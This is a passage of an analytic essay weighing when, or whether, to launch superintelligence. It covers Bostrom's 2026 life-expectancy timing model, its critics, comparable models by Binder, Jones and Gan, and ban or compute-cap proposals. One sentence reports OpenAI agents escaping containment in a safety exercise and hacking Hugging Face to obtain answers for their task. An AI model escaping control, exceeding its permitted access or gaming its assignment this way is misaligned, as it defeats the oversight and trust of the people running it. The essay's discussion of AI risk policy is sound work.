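The risks other than AI add up to about 9%. If AI arrived tomorrow and removed all of them, it would lower the total risk by about nine percentage points, slightly less than the ten that Ord expects it to add. Removing half of that risk would lower the total by four or five points. AI might also increase some of these risks, since a tool that designs vaccines could help someone design a virus.

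Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage make up only 0.3 points of the total. But AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Ord thinks such disasters could kill billions of people without ending humanity. Preventing them would be worth far more than a 0.3-point reduction in the total, especially on the person-affecting view.

People could also delay building AI, rather than build it tomorrow or never. A risk of 9% a century is roughly 0.09% a year, close to the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Waiting ten years would therefore add at most about 0.9 percentage points of risk from other dangers. If people used that time to cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, the reduction would roughly offset the added risk. If they cut it to 5%, the reduction would be more than five times the added risk. If nobody made AI safer during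 the wait, the delay would only add risk.

These calculations depend on Ord's guesses, which he intends only to be the right order of magnitude. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that his figures for both AI and engineered pandemics are far too high. If the risk from AI were only 0.1% and his other figures were right, even a ten-year wait that made AI perfectly safe would increase the total risk. But if the risk from pandemics is also much lower, there is less reason to hurry.

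Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Covid had exposed weak institutions but also led to better vaccines.

Other forecasters give lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put them at 1% and 0.38%. Both groups considered AI more dangerous than nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but they badly underestimated AI's progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. They may therefore have underestimated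 the danger as well, though faster progress also means that any help AI can give against other dangers would come sooner.

### Andreessen's moral obligation

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made the best-known popular version of the claim that delay is a loss in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation" because intelligence has improved almost everything people care about, from medicine to wages, and AI will give everyone more of it.

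An obligation to build AI follows only if building it does less expected harm than waiting. Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction on the ground that AI, like a toaster, is not alive and has no goals. This is his weakest argument, because a chess program isn't alive either, yet it reliably takes its opponent's queen. He is more convincing when he asks what evidence would show that the danger was near, because a warning that nothing could disprove is a poor basis for law.

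Andreessen also argues that markets counter inequality, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone. Prices therefore fall until everyone has it, and customers get most of the benefit. He cites Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models. But Tesla's cheapest American model cost about $37,000 in late 2025, more than 18 years of average income in sub-Saharan Africa. Mobile phones are a better example, since they did reach most of the world's poor. Still, companies sell to people who can pay, and even a free chatbot doesn't give the labourer in Bengal the money to buy rice.

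He accuses some people who warn about AI of being paid to do so. His firm invests in AI companies, so by the same test readers should discount his optimism too.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen went further and called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them from existing. If so, deaths caused by a rushed AI should also count as murder, as should deaths from treatable diseases such as tuberculosis.

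### Cures that arrive too late

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the harm of delay more carefully in *The costs of caution* (2023). She was responding to a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people who don't have time to wait. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. If AI could do the work of hundreds of millions of excellent medical researchers, a cure for cancer that might otherwise come in 2200 could arrive within years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought fast AI progress might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development, because nobody could recover from the worst outcome.

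Trials and manufacturing would slow a cure down, but Piper's argument can still hold. AI might plan trials and run factories better, and a cure in 2045 would come much earlier than one in 2200.

The objection about access is harder to answer. About five million children under five die each year, many from pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria, which medicine can already prevent or treat. For children with these diseases, the delay that matters is in getting known remedies to their families. People with incurable cancers or dementia lose more from a delay in AI, if they could afford the new treatment.

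Accepting a risk also differs from imposing one on others. A dying patient may reasonably try a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her. Launching a dangerous superintelligence for her sake would put everyone else at risk, including healthy children, who have much more to lose.

Longer lives are a better reason to accept risk than more money is. *Faster, please!* describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, because people gain less from extra consumption the richer they are. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, since years of life gained can directly offset years put at risk. When Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026, he made the same comparison for people now alive.

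## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having bypass surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die during the operation, but without it she faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates over time. Whether and when to operate depends on how much life she could gain, how she feels about risk, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

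The disease in this analogy stands for ordinary mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

In 2003 Bostrom argued, on the impersonal view, that safety was worth delays of millions of years. The 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, on which even a 100-year delay matters because nearly everyone alive today would be dead by the end of it. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he says he may never do.

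### Where the 97% comes from

In the first model the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. If it succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. At that rate people live for about another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

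(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40, or risk < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is this high because the 1,400 more years that superintelligence would give people are 35 times the 40 they can expect now. If it gave them 60 more years instead, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for lives being better as well as longer. If each of those 60 years were ten times as good as a year today, the threshold would rise to 93%.

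### When another year of waiting pays

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and 1 person in 40 dies each year. The value of waiting one more year works out as follows:

1. Launching now gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life.
2. Waiting a year brings a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, which costs 1,120 ÷ 40 = 28 years. People also live through most of that year, so the net cost is about 27 years.
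3. Each percentage point taken off the risk adds 1% of 1,400 years, or 14 years.
4. Waiting therefore pays only if it cuts the risk by more than 27 ÷ 14, or about 1.9 percentage points.

In symbols, with m₀ for yearly mortality before the launch (1/40), m₁ for mortality after it (1/1,400) and p for the risk,

break-even cut in risk per year = m₀(1 − p) − m₁ = 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007 ≈ 0.019

The formula for the best waiting time in Bostrom's Appendix A agrees with this. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r,

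best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

This is above zero exactly when p₀r, the initial yearly fall in risk, is greater than the break-even cut. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk then falls by about two percentage points in the first year, barely enough to justify waiting. The best wait is eight months, and the risk at launch is 18.6%.

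The break-even cut is smaller when the risk is higher, because people lose less by delaying a launch that will probably kill them. It falls from 2.3 percentage points a year at a risk of 5% to 1.2 at 50% and 0.4 at 80%. At a risk of 5%, researchers would therefore have to remove nearly half of the remaining risk in a year to justify waiting.

The optimal wait in the model is longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is 9.4 years if they remove a tenth of the risk each year. If they remove nine tenths a year, it is 1.7 years, because little risk remains by then. If they remove only a hundredth, the risk falls so slowly that the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even though everyone alive would face a 50% chance of death.

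### Discounting and caution

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the remaining life people already expect, instead of 35 times as much.

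Bostrom also accounts for most people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He treats the value of a person's remaining life as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling that life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A 50% chance of that is worth 0.84 times as much as the life the person already has, so they would refuse the coin flip.

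The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
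| The same, and caution about risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

*The waits assume that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.*

An ordinary discount rate alone more than halves the 97% figure. The waiting times change less, and in every row they are short enough for most people now alive to see the launch. But launching is still very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and launch with a risk of about 21%. If safety research halved the risk every year instead, they would launch after 3.6 years with a risk of about 4%.

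### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. Later it slows down as they run out of easier problems. In his main scenarios the risk falls at these yearly rates after AGI becomes available:

- 70% for the first three or four months
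- 25% for the next year
- 5% or 10% for the following five years
- 2% after that

If the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, it falls to about 14% after the first burst and to 10.5% a year later. At the slower of the two middle rates, another year would then lower it by only about half a percentage point. In the model, it is therefore best to launch after 1.3 years.

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker also shorten the time before AGI exists. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to eliminate the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be built quickly, with a brief pause before it is used at full scale.

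The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress after AGI arrives. The model assumes this burst removes the same fraction of the risk whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. If they needed those years to develop tests and tools, skipping them would waste much of the pause. Nobody has measured these rates, and Bostrom chose them to illustrate the pattern.

A pause also requires someone who is able to carry it out. Bostrom prefers that the leading company use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. He worries that government bans could push the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

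Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. In this version, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. This works only if the people in charge are willing to hold off launching when a test fails.

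Better medicine would lower the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if people knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year wait does today. He notes that specialised AI might produce such medicine, which is close to the path Hassabis said he would have preferred. Bostrom does not estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, although the best launch date may depend on it as much as on safety research.

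### Less to lose and less time to wait

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk is 20%, the break-even formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should wait another year only if waiting cuts the risk by at least 7.9 percentage points. For someone with 60 years left, a cut of 1.3 points is enough. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

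Prioritarians should therefore favour an earlier date than utilitarians who count only people now alive. This is a serious challenge to anyone who opposes advanced AI on behalf of the poor. A man of 70 with failing kidneys is much less likely than a healthy professor of 35 to survive a twenty-year wait for a safer launch.

The argument about time fits the old and the sick better than the poor. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom accepts that poor countries have younger populations but says this narrows the gap in remaining years without reversing it, which is doubtful. In sub-Saharan Africa, life expectancy is about 62 and the median age is about 19, a difference of 43 years. In Europe, the figures are about 79 and 43, a difference of 36. By the rough subtraction Bostrom uses for the whole world, the average person in sub-Saharan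 Africa has more time to wait than the average European.

The remaining argument is that the poor have less to lose. It is strongest if the launch would greatly improve their lives, which depends on whether they get a share of what superintelligence produces.

### A full cup at seventy

Prioritarians also have to decide how a person's age affects how badly off she is. Bostrom considers several answers. One counts people with few years left as worse off, which gives the old extra weight and favours launching sooner. Another counts people who have already lived long as better off, which gives the young extra weight and favours waiting.

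He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just because she has lived less so far. Bostrom thinks the total length of a life is a more plausible measure, and it is the same for both.

The "full cup" view favours waiting most strongly. On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup holds no more water. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth very little. If a launch carried a 20% risk, a healthy 10-year-old who can expect to reach 70 would lose an average of 12 of the 60 years that count, and she could gain only by having a better life. Her 75-year-old grandmother would have little to lose either way. Because the young have more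 at stake and have had fewer of the years that count, a prioritarian who held this view would wait much longer.

Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored people's health and their friends lived on too. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives. But someone can agree that a 900th year would be worth having and still think that a child's first 70 years matter more. His objection doesn't refute this weaker form of the full cup view, which still favours waiting.

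### If only a tenth receive the long lives

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that the people who launch the AI might make enormous profits, but he treats these questions as outside the paper's scope. A commenter called smith sfu ca on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, asked why the calculations always assume that everyone gets the longer life. Elites might keep the treatments for themselves, for example, or whole countries might go without.

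An illustration with made-up shares shows how much this matters. Suppose only 10% of people receive the long lives after a successful launch, and the other 90% carry on as before. Average life expectancy after a success is

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

Launching then raises the average at any risk below 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. But the 90% gain nothing from success and still die if the launch fails, so they lose at any risk above zero. With a risk of 20%, the results are as follows:

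| | Without a launch | With a launch |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% who receive treatment | 40 years | 1,120 years |
| The other 90% | 40 years | 32 years |
| Average | 40 years | 141 years |

The average more than triples, but nine people in ten lose eight years each. Even many prioritarians would have to accept this, because the winners gain 15 times as many years in total as the losers lose. They would object only if a year mattered more than 15 times as much to a loser as to a winner. Egalitarians would object much sooner, as would anyone who thinks it wrong to risk people's lives for benefits they will not share.

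The illustration also assumes that the 90% are certain to miss out. If every year counts equally, a person with only a 1% chance of receiving the treatment would gain on average from a launch with a 20% risk. A 3% discount rate raises the chance she would need to about 32%. A villager in Malawi who expects the medicine to reach her within twenty years, as mobile phones did, might reasonably want an early launch. If she expects never to get it, the prioritarian argument for speed becomes an argument for waiting. Even if she is old, sick and poor, she should want the launch delayed for as long as delay makes it safer. Agreements made before the launch to share the gains would therefore give her a reason to accept the risk, as well as making the outcome fairer.

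### Children, future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he admires Bostrom but finds the paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many people now alive care about. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

Commenters under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. One wrote that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for one's children is a reason to launch later and love for one's parents is a reason to launch sooner, so the two may roughly cancel. This answers the point about children already born, but not about the grandchildren people hope to have. He said that accounting for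 people's wish that the world not end would require the impersonal analysis he had put off.

People who care even a little about future people could wait much longer to launch superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, then by Bostrom's formula, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%. People willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait almost eleven years, when the risk would be about 6.4%. They could wait this long because life expectancy falls only slowly after the launch date that maximizes it.

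Häggström's other main objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter complained that in the surgery analogy, a planner makes the patient's decision. Bostrom answered that the patient does decide, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the choice. He added that the real outcome will probably come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

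That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it exposes a weakness in the analogy with surgery. Launching superintelligence would affect about eight billion people who disagree about when to do it, and some of the people building it expect to become very rich. Even a majority vote would let some people risk the lives of others.

Both Häggström and the commenter expect people to use the paper's slogans to argue for speed and to retreat to its caveats when challenged. Bostrom admitted this was plausible. Soon after the paper came out, Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quoted the abstract, including the line about surgery and the claim that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The abstract states that the analysis is person-affecting, but many readers will not know how much follows from that term.

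### What the 97% does not justify

Another commenter criticized the 97% figure. The first model is based only on average life expectancy, so a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody alive to continue humanity.

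Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, under assumptions that leave out distribution and the declining value of extra years. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same.

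He is right that critics should not treat the 97% as his recommendation. But the commenter pointed out that the same comparison applies to the later models. Launching at a 21% risk is the best choice in one of them, which equates that gamble with killing about a fifth of humanity to give everyone else longer lives. Few people would accept that trade either. Death is also the worst possible result in the models, but some failures could leave people alive under human or artificial rulers they could never remove.

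### Binder, Jones and Gan on the same choice

Damon Binder published a simpler model in 2021 that protects humanity as a whole. In it, waiting costs something only because another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. The best time to launch comes when the risk from AI has fallen to

background danger ÷ (background danger + rate of safety progress)

With a background danger of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the best level of risk for humanity is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%. If the background danger is an individual's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, the result is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%, close to the 18.6% in Bostrom's model. So the two differ mainly in whose death counts as the harm of waiting. On the same assumptions about safety, people concerned with their own survival would accept about twenty times the risk that is best for humanity.

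Binder concluded from this that safer AI could make a catastrophe more likely if selfish people control it. Suppose a new safety method cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 15%, and a country's leader would launch at any risk below 20%. He would have waited without the method, but now he launches, and humanity faces a 15% risk that it might otherwise have avoided.

In Bostrom's summary, Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that life today is worth 6 units and unlimited wealth could raise that to only 7. Then no risk above 1/7, or about 14%, is worth taking for money. If instead every tenfold rise in income added 2.3 units, becoming a million times richer would bring the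 total to about 20 and justify a risk of about 70%. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, and Bostrom's model allows so much risk because it falls under that exception.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does not put a value on longer lives. Gan asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The numbers in Gan's example come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements:

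1. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.
2. To respect the ceiling, researchers must make the final system about 57 times safer, which means halving its danger almost six times.
3. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
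4. The deadline allows 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no plan could keep both promises.

Gan proposes that a company spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as the example assumes. Even at that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. The company's customers would get nothing for two and a half years.

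| Model | What waiting costs | Assumption that drives the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2026 | Deaths of people now alive | Everyone who survives the launch gets a very long life | Launch within years, sometimes at a risk near 20% |
| Binder, 2021 | Exposure of humanity to other disasters | Those disasters are unlikely in any one year | Wait until the risk is about 1% |
| Jones, 2024 | Slower growth | How much extra wealth adds to welfare | Accept much more risk if AI also saves lives |
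| Gan, 2026 | A rival catching up, and lost services | Safety research is productive enough | A year's delay can cut the risk from 75% to 8% |

Gan also tests Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end. In the basic example, a year-long pause works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start is still best if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive. Waiting about nine months is clearly better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom's case for a late pause is stronger because he assumes that the arrival of AGI makes safety research at least eleven times as fast. If the true figure is nearer three, companies that hurry to build AGI and plan to be careful afterwards may be giving up their best chance to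 make it safe.

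## Proposals to forgo superintelligence and keep narrower AI

Bostrom and Gan compare dates for launching superintelligence, but many of its opponents think people can get most of what they want from AI without ever launching it. If they are right, a world without it need not stagnate.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has worked out this idea in most detail. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems by three traits:

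- Intelligence: how well a system does the tasks it takes on.
- Generality: how many kinds of task it can do.
- Autonomy: how much it can do without people directing it.

He would let people build systems with one or two of these traits. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent but does only one job. A self-driving taxi is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot can answer any question but has little autonomy, because it then waits for the next one. A system that is strong in all three could replace people instead of helping them, and would be the hardest to control. According to the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, nobody should build one until its makers can guarantee that it is secure.

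Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he says his plan does not mean giving up the promise of AI. Under it, people could still use AI to speed up science, raise productivity and avoid drudgery, but they would keep making the decisions.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre wants a worldwide cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure autonomy. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cap would allow a model trained with about fifty times as much computation. Companies would have to report their computing power, and the hardware could enforce some rules. Keep The Future Human describes chips that connect only to approved partners, and training runs that produce a cryptographic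 proof of how much computation they used.

The other main limit is legal liability. Aguirre would class building highly capable, general and autonomous AI as "abnormally dangerous", a legal term for activities such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Makers of AI tools would face lighter rules, which would give companies a reason to build tools instead.

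An international agency would set the cap. Keep The Future Human says the agency could lower it when better algorithms let people do more with less computation, or raise it once developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

### A halt, a statement and a bill

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want all governments to stop work towards superintelligence. They would ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods, and owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Governments would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a treaty that would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only on biology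 and unable to talk or plan, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

In October 2025, Aguirre's institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement's introduction says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, which probably helped such different people agree on it.

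Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test would outlaw much of what most people call AGI. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes a slightly higher bar, under which a system must exceed human ability. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

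Sanders could cite a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, though Fortune gives it little chance in a Republican Congress.

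The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until the department issued safety rules. Casar told reporters that the pause would not cover all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AI that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous at once, and any model above the cap | Until its makers can guarantee that it is secure | The agency raises the cap |
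| Yudkowsky and Soares | All progress towards superintelligence | Indefinitely, perhaps for decades | People learn to build it safely, possibly after making themselves smarter |
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait | Permanently | Congress changes the law |
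| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing the most advanced AI | Temporarily | The new department issues its rules |

The conditions for ending a ban matter most on the impersonal view. Only the bill's ban is formally permanent, but Aguirre's could last just as long, because it requires proof that a superintelligence is safe and nobody knows how to provide that. The October statement's condition is easier to meet, since scientists can reach a consensus without a proof.

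### Traits that today's AI already has

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

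*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers (another listed trait) and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article adds that people could be guilty through recklessness, without intending to break the law.

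This is a strong objection to the drafting, and it also applies to narrow AI, because the listed traits describe what a system can do rather than how general it is. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. A tool that designs proteins for vaccines might also help someone design a toxin. A court might read the list more sensibly, but a small company working on malaria might be unwilling to risk 20 years in prison on that possibility.

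In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. This ban would be much less likely to cover a poker program or a vaccine tool, but it would still affect the leading companies. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research.

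### What AlphaFold achieved

Protein-structure prediction is the best evidence that people can get large benefits without AGI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020, half a century of such work had produced about 170,000 structures, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on them.

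To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold first compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold uses many such clues to place every atom, then refines its answer by feeding it back in several times. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, its median score was 92 out of 100, about as accurate as an experiment.

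DeepMind later released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. It says over three million researchers have used them, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. Scientists at Oxford used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of a protein that the malaria parasite needs to spread through mosquitoes and that a vaccine could target.

The AI weather models that helped Indian farmers are another narrow success. Both kinds of system fit easily under any of the proposed caps. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly a 300th of the strictest cap. ESM3, one of the largest protein models, took about 10²⁴, which is right at that cap but only a thousandth of Aguirre's.

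### What narrow AI would miss

AlphaFold and the weather models each had a precise question to answer and thousands of correct answers to learn from, a combination that is hard to find elsewhere. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, but there is no comparable collection of successful dementia treatments from which a narrow model could learn.

General models have also outperformed specialised ones on the tasks the specialised ones were built for. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. Some of the AI proofs of 2026 combined techniques from distant fields, which a system trained in one field can't do. The think tank ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness*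 (2026) argues that a ban would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. The mathematical results make this argument more plausible than it would be based on AlphaFold alone.

But Aguirre's plan would allow more than narrow AI. His rule about the three traits would permit a model that writes a proof and returns it to a person, because such a model is intelligent and general without being very autonomous. His cap on training computation might still rule it out, since companies had been increasing the computation in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year, a trend that would have taken them past the cap of 10²⁷ operations by 2026.

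How much people would lose by forgoing superintelligence depends on how much of the work narrower AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin F. Jones (2025) finds that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

| AI available | Time to develop the drug | Years saved |
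|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | – |
| Narrow tools that do two steps instantly | 8 years | 2 |
| Narrow tools that do five steps instantly | 5 years | 5 |
| General AI that does nine steps ten times as fast | 1.9 years | 8.1 |

Narrow tools would deliver most of the gain here only if people could build them for at least five of the ten steps. That seems possible in drug discovery, where researchers already have tools for predicting structures, designing molecules and checking for toxicity. It is less likely in a field where nobody yet knows what to look for.

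The difference matters less to someone who would get the drug late anyway. If the drug takes another 15 years to reach a clinic in Malawi, a patient there waits about 17 years with general AI and 20 with five narrow tools. She would gain far more from faster delivery. Some of the most useful AI for poor people so far has helped with delivery, including Togo's system for choosing whom to pay, which was narrow. So Aguirre's claim is more convincing for hunger and for diseases that doctors can already treat than for cancer, dementia or ageing.

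### A line that moves

A rule based on autonomy is hard to enforce because a programmer can turn a passive model into an agent, even if the company that trained it sold it as a tool. The programmer writes a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result back to the model. This is one reason Aguirre relies on a cap as well as the three traits.

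Better algorithms weaken the cap, however. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If this continued for six years, the agency would have to lower the cap about 700-fold just to keep capabilities from rising. At the start, a company would need roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months to reach the cap. Six years later, about 440 of them could achieve the same performance in the same time. Those 440 chips would fit in an ordinary office building, where inspectors could miss them far more easily than a data centre holding 320,000.

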